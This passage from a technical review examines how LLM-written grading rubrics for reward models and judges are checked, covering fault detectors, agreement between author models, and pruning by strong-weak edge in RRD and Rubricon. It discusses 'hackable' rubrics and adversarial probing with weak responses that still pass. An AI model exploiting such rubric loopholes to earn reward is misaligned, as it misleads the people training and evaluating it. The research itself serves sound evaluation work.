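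For the first test, Qi and colleagues wrote a prompt that gives a model the full list of failure modes, with examples of rubrics that do and don't have each one. The model reads a task and its rubric and names the failure modes that apply. It has to justify each label and quote the offending text, so a person can easily check the labels.

They measured the detectors' performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged rubrics that really have the fault) with recall (the share of faulty rubrics that the detector flags):

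$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 of 1 is perfect, but 0.5 is not a natural baseline. Flagging every rubric without reading any gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of rubrics with the fault. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is already high for a common fault. The table uses estimates of $p$ from the 49 human-written and model-written rubrics in the earlier RIFT table, so the baselines are approximate.

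| Failure mode | Estimated share with the fault | F1 from flagging every rubric | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 73% | 0.85 | 0.861 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 37% | 0.54 | 0.750 |
| Ungrounded | 45% | 0.62 | 0.444 |
| Hackable | 8% | 0.15 | 0.000 |

The detector for subjective rubrics does little better than flagging all 50 rubrics, even though its result looks the best of the three. The two would do equally well if 38 of the rubrics were subjective, which is only one or two more than the estimate. The detector for misaligned or rigid rubrics does much better than flagging everything. The detector for ungrounded rubrics does worse than flagging everything, unless fewer than about 29% of the 50 had that fault.

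The detector for hackable rubrics didn't correctly identify any. There were probably only about four, though, and a detector that catches half of such rubrics would miss all four about 6% of the time. All the detectors' scores may be too high, because Qi and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 50 rubrics they used for testing.

### Planting faults in good rubrics

Aich and colleagues started with 60 rubrics written by human experts. For each of eight failure modes, they had one model introduce that failure into half the criteria in every rubric, which produced 480 damaged rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, along with their tasks, and labeled each rubric with one of the eight failure modes or "none".

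It was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It identified all 60 misaligned rubrics, but it gave that label to about 180 in total. It identified none of the 60 ungrounded rubrics, which fits the poor result in the earlier test. As with the invoice totals, ungrounded criteria can be clear to read.

Opus also reported faults in 82% of the undamaged originals. Some of these objections may be justified, since RIFT's annotators also found many faults in human-written rubrics. Planting a fault tests whether a model notices it, but doesn't establish that the original had no other faults.

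Narrower questions may work better than asking a model to name the fault. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five different specialists, each of whom voted on whether a criterion was essential. They summarised the votes with the content validity ratio, a measure from educational testing:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of "essential" votes and $N$ is the size of the panel. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two give −0.2. The average ratio fell most when the planted fault was hackability. A model can therefore notice padding when it has to judge whether each criterion is essential, at least when half the rubric is padding.

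A classifier that combined 17 measurements of this kind identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Opus. The comparison is unfair because the classifier used the change from each rubric's undamaged original, which Opus did not have and which does not exist for a newly written rubric.

Some scores can also rise when a rubric gets worse. Merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's average relevance, although a merged criterion is harder to grade consistently. An author model that revises its rubrics to raise this score could learn to merge all its criteria.

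The panel's votes can also help check the weights. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, criteria with larger weights tended to get fewer "essential" votes. Aich and colleagues call these weights backwards, but one model plays all five roles on the panel, so the votes could be wrong instead.

### Whether a good rating leads to better grading

Even an accurate rating of a rubric is useful only if it predicts how well the rubric will work. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* with pairs of responses from the hard subset of RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge responses. In this subset, the worse response has the more attractive style. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Tulu3-8B, wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated every rubric from 1 to 5.

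The researchers selected 300 pairs that had at least one highly rated and one poorly rated rubric. For each author model, they trained a judge from the same base model, then measured how often the judge picked the better response.

| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3 accuracy | Tulu3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 74.7% | 58.5% |
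| Rated 1 or 2 | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The judge and the responses stayed the same, so the differences came from the rubrics. GPT-5's ratings separated useful rubrics from harmful ones, and using a bad rubric was worse than using none.

However, GPT-5 had more information than a model that reads criteria before any responses exist. It saw both responses and was told to rate how well the rubric would distinguish them. The prompt didn't say which response was better, but GPT-5 could often work that out. The models that wrote the rubrics also saw the responses, and their rubrics sometimes contain the answer. In one maths example, a criterion checks whether the response gives 72 or an incorrect sum such as 120, which are the final answers of the two responses. GPT-5 gave that rubric a 4. A model that sees only the prompt and the criteria might be much worse at sorting rubrics.

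### Training a judge to ignore bad rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a judge to decide for itself whether to trust a rubric. This required examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, which they found by measuring each rubric's effect. The base model wrote 16 rubrics for each response pair, then judged the pair with and without each one. Its margin with rubric $r$ is

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{better} \mid r) - \log p(\text{worse} \mid r)$$

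where "better" is the response that the dataset labels as preferred. A positive margin means that the model favours that response. If $m_0$ is the margin without a rubric, the rules are

$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0, m_0) \qquad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$$

A helpful rubric must lead the model to the preferred response and, if the model was already right, increase its confidence. The researchers kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. They trained the author model to write rubrics more like the helpful ones. They rewarded the judge for choosing the preferred response and for correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards its verdict and has it judge again without the rubric.

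With Qwen3, this judge scored 87.8% on all of RM-Bench, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. The average gain across four benchmarks was 3.8 points for Qwen3 and 3.3 for Tulu3. The method uses more than twice as much text per judgement. But on one benchmark it still led Qwen3's ordinary judge by about two points when that judge used the same amount of computation to take repeated votes.

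The benefit was largest when most rubrics were bad. When nine in ten rubrics were poorly rated, Qwen3's accuracy was 70% with the new judge and 52% with the ordinary one. The weaker Tulu3 judge sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when nine in ten were good.

Kawabata and Sugawara also read 80 of Qwen3's rubrics from before the training and 80 from after, without knowing which were which. The number with ambiguous criteria fell from 27 to 4, but the number with needlessly strict ones rose from 10 to 15, which makes sense because an unnecessary requirement can still separate two responses. After training, 38 of the 80 rubrics still had at least one fault.

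Labelling rubrics by their effect also confuses the quality of the criterion with the quality of the judge. If the base model misreads a sound rubric and chooses the wrong response, the rubric gets the label "misleading". A rubric that rewards an irrelevant feature can get the label "helpful" if the preferred response happens to have that feature.

### What is left for people

A second model is most useful for faults that are visible in the text, such as overlap and contradictions. One of the poorly rated rubrics in C2, for a programming task, requires the answer to use a list for its results and also forbids using one. A careful reader could notice that without knowing any programming. Detecting overlap may not require a reader, since Aich and colleagues' measure of similarity between criteria responded only to planted duplicates.

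The second model can't find other faults just by reading the criteria. It can tell that a rubric is hackable only by coming up with a poor response that still meets every criterion. To catch a factual error, it needs either a source to check or better knowledge than the model that wrote the criterion, and different models may get the same fact wrong. It may therefore approve a criterion that contains a false medical claim because the criterion is specific and easy to grade.

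People still have to write the guidelines, label enough rubrics to test the model that applies them, and read samples of what it keeps and deletes. In Wang and colleagues' system, experts write the general criteria from which models derive the rubrics. When the experts disagree with the judge, they examine the case and decide whether the fault lies in the response, the judge's decision, the rubric or the general criterion behind it.

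People save time by reviewing only the flagged rubrics if there are few false alarms. A model that objected to 82% of sound rubrics, as Opus did with the expert-written originals, would flag about 5,600 of 6,872 rubrics even if all of them were sound.

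## Agreement among independent author models

A model that reviews another model's criteria may accept a false one because it sounds specific. Researchers can also have several models independently write rubrics for the same prompt, then compare them. If one model invents a drug dose or requires a particular software library, the others probably won't write the same criterion, so it stands out. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

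### Three measurements with one name

Researchers use the word "agreement" for three measurements. Semantic matching compares what two authors' criteria require. Score correlation compares how two authors' rubrics rank the same responses. Judge agreement compares the verdicts of several judges who use the same rubric.

Only semantic matching and score correlation test the author models. Judge agreement shows whether different judges can apply a rubric the same way, which they can do even with a criterion as bad as those in the savings rubric. Score correlation tests the author models only if the same judge uses both rubrics, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the judges.

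Two rubrics with the same criteria can rank different responses first if their weights differ. In the warfarin example, the second reply beats the first by 2.6 points to 2.2. If another author writes the same four criteria but gives the 150-word limit a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the first reply wins by 2.7 points to 2.6. Rubrics with no criteria in common can also produce the same ranking if the best responses do everything well.

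### How far the criteria overlap

Measuring overlap requires deciding when two criteria count as the same. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) defines a new criterion as overlapping if it has the same intent as an existing one, is a narrower or broader version of it, or has at least 70% of its meaning already covered. A model estimates that percentage. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) reports that the results of such matching depend on how the prompt defines similarity. A 60% overlap between two models' criteria is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same prompt, such as the overlap between two drafts by one model.

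*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) lists rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote for the same tasks, which allows a small count of shared criteria. For dialogue, Llama wrote five criteria and GPT-4o wrote seven. Both included coherence, relevance and engagement, so they shared three of nine distinct criteria. For summaries of biomedical papers, each wrote seven. Both included relevance, accuracy and clarity, and Llama's "completeness" is probably the same as GPT-4o's "coverage", which would make four shared criteria out of ten. These criteria are broad because they cover a whole type of task. Criteria for a single prompt are more specific, so two author models may well share fewer of them.

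Even a perfect match doesn't show that the criteria are right. *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write criteria ten times for each task. The drafts were alike, with average similarities of 0.75 to 0.82 on a measure where identical criteria score 1. But human experts deleted 32% to 79% of the criteria, depending on the type of task. For a request to describe period dramas briefly, for example, they removed "creativity" and "tone" and added "conciseness". Author models have improved a lot since then, but a model can still repeat a needless criterion in every draft.

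### Comparing the scores

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether the choice of author model matters. They train AI agents to use software tools safely, using a rubric that GPT-5.1 writes for each task. The rubric covers which tools the agent calls, what information it gives them, what it tells the user and how much it helps.

The comparison used a sample of 200 training tasks, of which 100 were harmful, 50 sensitive and 50 benign. Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote rubrics for the same tasks, and people revised GPT-5.1's rubrics to create a reference. An agent then attempted each task eight times, and the same attempts were scored with every rubric for that task. Code checks every type of criterion except refusal, which a small model judges, so judging errors can have had little effect on the comparison.

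Scores run from −1 to 1. Let $s_i^m$ be the average score that author $m$'s rubric gives to the eight attempts at task $i$, and $s_i^h$ the average from the human-revised rubric. The error for a category $d$ with $N_d$ tasks is the mean absolute difference:

$$\text{error}_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i \in d} \left| s_i^m - s_i^h \right|$$

The overall error weights harmful tasks at 0.5 and the other two categories at 0.25 each. To measure how much a single author model varies, Loye and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 write its rubrics five times and averaged the same difference over all ten pairs of drafts.

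| Comparison | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and the human-revised reference | 0.1387 | 0.1860 | 0.0671 | 0.1147 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and the reference | 0.1695 | 0.2038 | 0.0680 | 0.1273 |
| Qwen3.5 and the reference | 0.1096 | 0.2466 | 0.0943 | 0.1362 |
| GPT-5.1 and its own other drafts | 0.1655 | 0.1745 | 0.0701 | 0.1203 |

An error of 0.1147 is about 6% of the two-point range. Loye and colleagues treat GPT-5.1's low error as support for using it as the author, but the comparison favors GPT-5.1 because the reference is a corrected version of its own rubrics. Gemini wrote its rubrics from scratch, and they were almost as close to the reference as two GPT-5.1 drafts were to each other. The differences between author models are therefore hard to distinguish from the variation between drafts.

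A shared template also made it much easier for the author models to agree. It gave them all the same four dimensions and types of criteria, along with notes on what to look for, which GPT-5.1 had written when it created the task. The template labelled each task as harmful, sensitive or benign and generally told the author model to require a refusal for harmful ones, which may be why the errors on harmful tasks are so small.

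Averaging scores over the eight attempts can hide another kind of disagreement. Suppose one rubric gives four attempts a 1 and the other four a −1, and a second rubric does the reverse. Both average 0, so the error is 0. But GRPO training uses only the differences among the eight scores, so these rubrics would train the agent in opposite directions. Correlating the two rubrics' scores within each group of eight would reveal this.

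The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than all three models' rubrics. Loye and colleagues conclude that people mainly tightened criteria that were vague or too permissive. The revision could matter a great deal to training if it lowered only the scores of unsafe attempts, but it would make no difference if it lowered all eight scores equally. Comparing the models' rubrics with each other would not have exposed the problem, because all three were too lenient.

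*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) shows that the choice of author can matter much more. It reports results for four author models, with GPT-4.1-mini always making the final judgement. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is correct, accuracy ranged from 64.0% with GPT-4.1 as the author to 86.2% with GLM-5.1. These two authors' rubrics must therefore have produced different results on at least 22% of the pairs. On another benchmark, Chat-Hard, accuracy ranged only from 73.4% to 76.0%. The rubrics may still have disagreed there, because two authors can be equally accurate and fail on different pairs.

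### Shared headings produce agreement

A shared template can create much of the agreement between author models. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested this with Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 100 writing tasks. When each model wrote its own rubric for a task and scored responses with it, the scores had an average correlation of 0.24. When all three models received the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to 0.62.

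Song and colleagues say that the shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement. This is the increase divided by the final correlation, using unrounded averages:

$$\frac{0.6225 - 0.239}{0.6225} \approx 0.62$$

Sharing the whole rubric instead of the headings produced correlations of about 0.59 to 0.65, so the shared criteria added little or nothing.

Each model in this experiment used its own rubric, so the author and the judge changed together. With a fully shared rubric, the judges' scores still correlated at only about 0.6, so the further drop to 0.24 probably comes from the rubrics. The experiment covered responses from two models. It also tested writing, which has no single standard of quality, and authors might agree more about a task with a correct answer.

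One of Song and colleagues' examples shows why the lower agreement isn't necessarily worse. The task was to write an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company, and the response proposed a business that China had banned in 2021. With a common checklist, Gemini gave the response 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. When each model instead recalled relevant knowledge and then wrote its own rubric, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The models disagreed because only some now penalised a serious flaw. But the study has no human ratings, so it can't show which rubrics were more accurate overall.

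### What agreement among judges can show

Siro and colleagues mainly measured judge agreement. Five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral, Llama and Qwen) wrote and applied rubrics on four datasets of dialogue, instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. To test whether a rubric works for other models, the researchers had judges score the dialogue and biomedical summaries with rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. They report the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. It is 1 when the judges give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated.

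| Author of the rubric | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.73 to 0.81 | below 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | below 0.2 |

The table in this work compares judges using the same rubric, so it gives little evidence about whether the author models' criteria favored the same qualities. The survey by Chen and colleagues nevertheless cites the work as evidence that rubrics differ depending on which model writes them, which would make it a mistake to write a rubric once and use it with every model. The two author models' lists overlapped about as much for biomedical summaries as for dialogue, but the judges agreed far less on the summaries. The judges may have lacked biomedical knowledge, or the summaries may have been too similar in quality to rank. Current models have much more medical knowledge, so the biomedical result may no longer hold.

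Judges can also agree more without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model splits a rubric into smaller criteria and adds examples on which five judges already agree. This increased the judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people.

### When authors make the same mistakes

A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes weaken a consensus. Suppose two models each decide whether a criterion is sound, and each is wrong about 20% of the criteria. Let $e$ be this error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The probabilities that both are wrong and that both are right are

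$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-e)^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

The term $\rho\,e(1-e)$ is the covariance of the errors. It is zero if they are independent. There are only two possible verdicts, so the models also agree whenever both are wrong. The share of agreed verdicts that are wrong is therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{both wrong}) + P(\text{both right})}$$

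If two models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no judgments and their errors are independent, both are wrong in $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or 5.9%, of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong and the probability that both are right each rise by $0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.08$, and the share becomes $0.12/(0.12+0.72)$, or 14.3%.

| Error correlation | How often the models agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
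|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 20.0% |

Models whose errors are more correlated agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a criterion is correct. A high agreement rate alone is therefore not enough reason to trust the criteria.

The correlation between author models' errors on rubric criteria is uncertain, but evidence from other tasks suggests it is well above zero. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The forecasting results may overstate the problem, because an unforeseeable event surprises every forecaster. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studied a task closer to rubric writing, found that language models acting as judges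 repeated another model's errors more often than independent judges would.

Using author models from different developers should reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an architecture. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors. Better author models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but comparing their criteria may miss a larger proportion of those mistakes.

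Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer.

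### What consensus discards

A majority vote can also delete a good criterion that only one author model writes. For the warfarin question, this would happen if one model required the reply to list the signs of internal bleeding and the other two did not.

Suppose each of three authors has a 50% chance of including a particular necessary criterion and a 10% chance of including a particular bad one. If the authors are independent, the rule for combining their rubrics has these effects:

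| Keep a criterion if it comes from | Necessary criterion kept | Bad criterion kept |
|---|---|---|
| All three authors | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| At least two authors | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| Any author | 87.5% | 27.1% |

Requiring the models to agree removes nearly all the bad criteria but reduces coverage. Pooling all their criteria improves coverage but lets in more mistakes. Neither rule can recover a criterion that every model misses. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by leading models fall short of expert-written ones, which suggests that such omissions are common.

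Filtering by judge agreement can be just as wasteful. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used models to write 14,450 criteria for reports on 104 financial questions. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied each criterion to ten reports, and the paper kept only the 3,687 criteria (26%) on which they were unanimous for all ten. On a sample of single verdicts, the judges were unanimous 84.8% of the time. If their disagreements were spread at random, only $0.848^{10}$, or 19%, of the criteria would survive ten reports, so even a fairly clear criterion is likely to fail this test.

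Three financial analysts gave their own verdicts on the same sample. They were unanimous on 245 of the 616 items that had split the judges, so the filter probably deletes many criteria that people could apply consistently. The analysts assessed only whether reports met the criteria, not whether the criteria were worth having. Luan and colleagues call the final set "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

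### Pooling criteria from several authors

Some projects pool criteria from several author models to improve coverage. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and then uses another model to merge duplicates and resolve conflicts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this step scored 65.0 on HealthBench, compared with 63.8 without it, and 75.6 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, compared with 74.1. These gains are small, and repeated training runs might vary by as much.

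Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, get different criteria from a single model by giving it five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They pool the criteria and remove only exact duplicates. With a small Qwen model as both author and judge, the pooled rubrics scored 55.1% on JudgeBench. Rubrics pooled from five drafts without roles scored 45.1%, so the roles seem to help more than repeated drafting alone.

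Part of the gain may come from having more criteria, though. Guessing would get half of JudgeBench's pairs right, so a score of 45.1% suggests that ties count as errors. Longer rubrics produce fewer ties, and drafts written without roles may lose more criteria when exact duplicates are removed.

When Fu and colleagues also had a model merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones, the JudgeBench score fell from 55.1% to 47.1%. They suggest that merging loses useful criteria, and that a point deserves extra weight when several roles raise it. Ties may again explain part of the drop. The drop doesn't contradict the RubricHub result, which compares merged criteria from several models with one model's criteria, not with an unmerged pool.

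One of their examples resembles the SQL request. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, which lists thousands. The ordinary rubric requires the response to cover them all. The pooled rubric rewards a response for acknowledging that this is impractical and narrowing the scope. The SQL rubric lacked a feasibility criterion like this one.

But the pooled rubric also has faults. It gives credit twice for admitting that the request is too broad, which accounts for 6 of the 25 points, and no criterion requires the response to analyse a company. Fu and colleagues' example of a passing answer explains how to choose and analyse companies but, at least as printed, doesn't analyse one.

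Researchers can also merge criteria by their scores instead of their wording. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had several runs of a model each propose criteria for feedback given during surgery, scored all the feedback on every criterion, and grouped the criteria whose scores rose and fell together. The combined rubric predicted three of four behavioural outcomes better than any single run's rubric did. This method needs many responses to the same kind of task, so it suits a shared rubric better than a new one for each prompt. It can also merge two different requirements if good responses usually meet both.

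### The human work

Models can write and compare the rubrics without human help, but people have to interpret the result. A criterion from only one author model may be made up, or it may be a good idea that the others missed, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. People also need to read a random sample of the criteria that the models agree on, because any mistakes the models share will remain there.

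Goel and colleagues' 6,872 rubrics contain 68,720 criteria. By the earlier calculation, two models that are each wrong about 20% of them, with independent errors, would disagree on about 22,000 criteria and agree on the wrong verdict for about 2,700. With an error correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about 11,000 and agree on the wrong verdict for about 8,200. People who reviewed only the disagreements would have half as many to settle but would miss three times as many errors.

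A small set of expert labels can show whether the models' errors are independent or correlated. In a random sample of 200 criteria, two models with 20% error rates should both be wrong on about 8 if their errors are independent, and on about 24 if the correlation is 0.5. At the pace of Goel and colleagues' expert review, labelling 200 criteria would take at most 45 hours.

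## Testing criteria on responses known to be good or bad

Author models can all agree on a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. A more direct check is to apply the criterion to responses of known quality and see which ones pass. If the better responses pass more often, the criterion is probably useful. If every response passes, the criterion can't help rank them. If the worse responses pass more often, the criterion may be rewarding a fault.

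Exam boards check test questions in much the same way. They take the share of high-scoring students who answer a question correctly, subtract the share of low-scoring students who do, and call the difference the item discrimination index. A negative index often means that the answer key is wrong or that the wording misleads students who know the subject well. But the two groups are based on scores from the same exam, so a bad question can look fine if the exam is full of similar ones. Researchers who test rubrics can avoid this problem by using evidence other than rubric scores to decide which responses are good.

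### The strong-weak edge

The cheapest such evidence is the name of the model that wrote the response. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect several responses to a prompt from a strong model and several from a much weaker one. A judge then applies every criterion to all of them. A criterion's strong-weak edge is its pass rate on the strong model's responses minus its pass rate on the weak model's:

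$$e(c) = \frac{1}{|Y_s|}\sum_{y \in Y_s} \bar{v}(c,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Y_w|}\sum_{y \in Y_w} \bar{v}(c,y)$$

Here $Y_s$ and $Y_w$ are the two sets of responses, and $\bar{v}(c,y)$ is the share of repeated judge runs in which response $y$ passes criterion $c$. The edge ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a strong model writes five replies to the patient who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen, and a weak model writes three:

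| Criterion | Strong replies that pass | Weak replies that pass | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | +0.33 |
| Names a safer painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.47 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 | −0.80 |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The word-limit criterion has a negative edge because the strong model wrote longer replies. Deleting it seems right, since the patient set no limit. But if the patient had asked for a short answer, the strong model might still have written too much, and deleting the criterion would then remove something the patient wanted.

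The last criterion has an edge of zero because no reply told the patient to stop taking warfarin. It doesn't help rank these eight replies, but it would matter if a model in training started to give that advice. An edge of zero or below is therefore a good reason to reread a criterion before deciding whether to delete it.

### The filter that came first

Tkachenko and colleagues adapted the edge from a filter in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, which introduced recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) in February 2026. An author model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial list of criteria. When more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and has the author model propose two finer ones. It discards any criterion on which Llama3-8B's output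 scores higher than GPT-4o's, and any that overlaps with or contradicts another. The process stops after a set number of rejected proposals, 15 in the main experiments.

The paper gives a mathematical reason for removing criteria with a negative edge. In a simplified case, $m$ equally weighted criteria each favour the better of two responses by an average margin $\mu$. Their verdicts also contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. The chance that the rubric picks the wrong response is then at most

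$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

This holds only if $\mu$ is positive, so adding criteria helps only if they tend to favor the better response. It also helps much less if the criteria are correlated. When $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, 20 independent criteria lower the limit to 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 59%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, and even infinitely many criteria would lower it only to 54%. RRD therefore also gives less weight to groups of correlated criteria.

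With GPT-4o as both rubric writer and judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. RRD raised it to 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with adjusted weights. The experiments don't include RRD without its edge filter, so the filter's contribution to this gain is unknown. GPT-4o wrote both responses in all 350 pairs, so a preference for its style can't explain the gain.

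The paper calls the filter a "conservative sanity-check" and warns that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. For such tasks, it recommends switching the filter off, comparing several strong models, or exempting the kinds of criteria that tend to give reversed results.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a sales email for a website-speed service that is as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The finished rubric has 30 criteria and no word limit. One criterion still mentions concise language, but others call for a metaphor, a case study, statistics and an outline of the technical process, so an email that met them all would be long.

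A second example is a trick question that asks how many apples are left if there are ten today and someone ate one yesterday. RRD's finished rubric rewards a response for telling an imaginative story about the apples. The filter would reject this criterion only if the weak model told such a story and the strong one didn't, so the criterion would pass if neither did.

### Rubricon step by step

Tkachenko and colleagues at the data company Handshake AI use the edge both to choose between drafts and to delete criteria. In their main experiments, GPT-5.1 writes the rubrics and the strong responses, Llama-3.1-8B writes the weak responses, and GPT-5 mini is the judge.

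1. **Draft.** GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics independently. It sees the prompt, the strong responses and any expert reference material, and labels each criterion Critical, Major or Minor, for weights of 5, 3 and 1.
2. **Select.** The judge applies each criterion three times to each of five strong and three weak responses. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the working rubric.
3. **Fill gaps.** A model adds useful criteria from the other four drafts. It never sees those that every response passes, or those that every weak response passes and every strong one fails.
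4. **Check the prompt.** A model lists the prompt's explicit requirements and writes a criterion for each one that the rubric doesn't cover.
5. **Probe with a bad response.** A model writes the weakest plausible response that still satisfies the rubric. A reviewing model, which sees the prompt and the response but not the rubric, lists the defects, and another call turns them into new criteria.
6. **Probe with a good response.** A model writes a response that meets every criterion, and a reviewing model lists what a careful answer would still need.
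7. **Prune.** The pipeline deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that a model thinks an evasive or weak response could pass.

Steps 3 to 7 can then run again on the improved rubric.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured the result by scoring eight new responses to each task with both the generated rubric and an expert-written one, then correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages below give equal weight to four benchmarks covering professional work, consumer questions and health.

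| Stage | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drafts | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Gaps filled | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Prompt checked | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probed with a bad response | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Probed with a good response | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruned | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Pruned again after a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

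The best rival method was RRD with adjusted weights, at 0.393. Rubricon beat it on all four benchmarks, and Rubricon's rubrics also worked better as training rewards. But on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of response pairs, Rubricon matched human preferences 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent that could build the rubric in any way. The standard errors are 1.9 points, so neither method is clearly better on this benchmark.

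The largest single gain in correlation, 0.026, came from writing a bad response that the rubric failed to penalize. Choosing a draft by its average edge added only 0.005. Pruning added 0.013 in the first round. In the second round, the additions lowered the correlation from 0.408 to 0.400, and pruning then raised it to 0.428.

The gain from the first round of pruning depends heavily on one small benchmark. Prof Bench contributes 28 tasks and HealthBench 1,704, but they count equally in the average. On the other three benchmarks, the first round raises the average only from 0.407 to 0.408, while the second raises it by 0.021.

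Pruning also combines the edge with a second test, in which a model reads the criteria and flags shallow ones. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report the two tests' separate effects. In the two rubrics they print in full, pruning removed eleven criteria, nine as shallow and two for their edge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a model read the criteria rather than from testing them on responses.

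Pooling all five drafts without deleting any criteria gave a correlation of 0.402, close to the result of Rubricon's first round, but the pooled rubrics averaged 103 criteria. Testing and pruning gave a slightly higher correlation with about a quarter as many criteria, which reduces the judge's work when it has to apply every criterion to every response in training.

### A peanut allergy

One printed rubric shows both the benefit and the danger of pruning. A user writes that a friend who ate peanuts has severe throat swelling and is turning pale, and asks whether to take over-the-counter medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both tell the user to call an ambulance. Claude's response scores higher on the physicians' criteria, 0.338 to 0.208.

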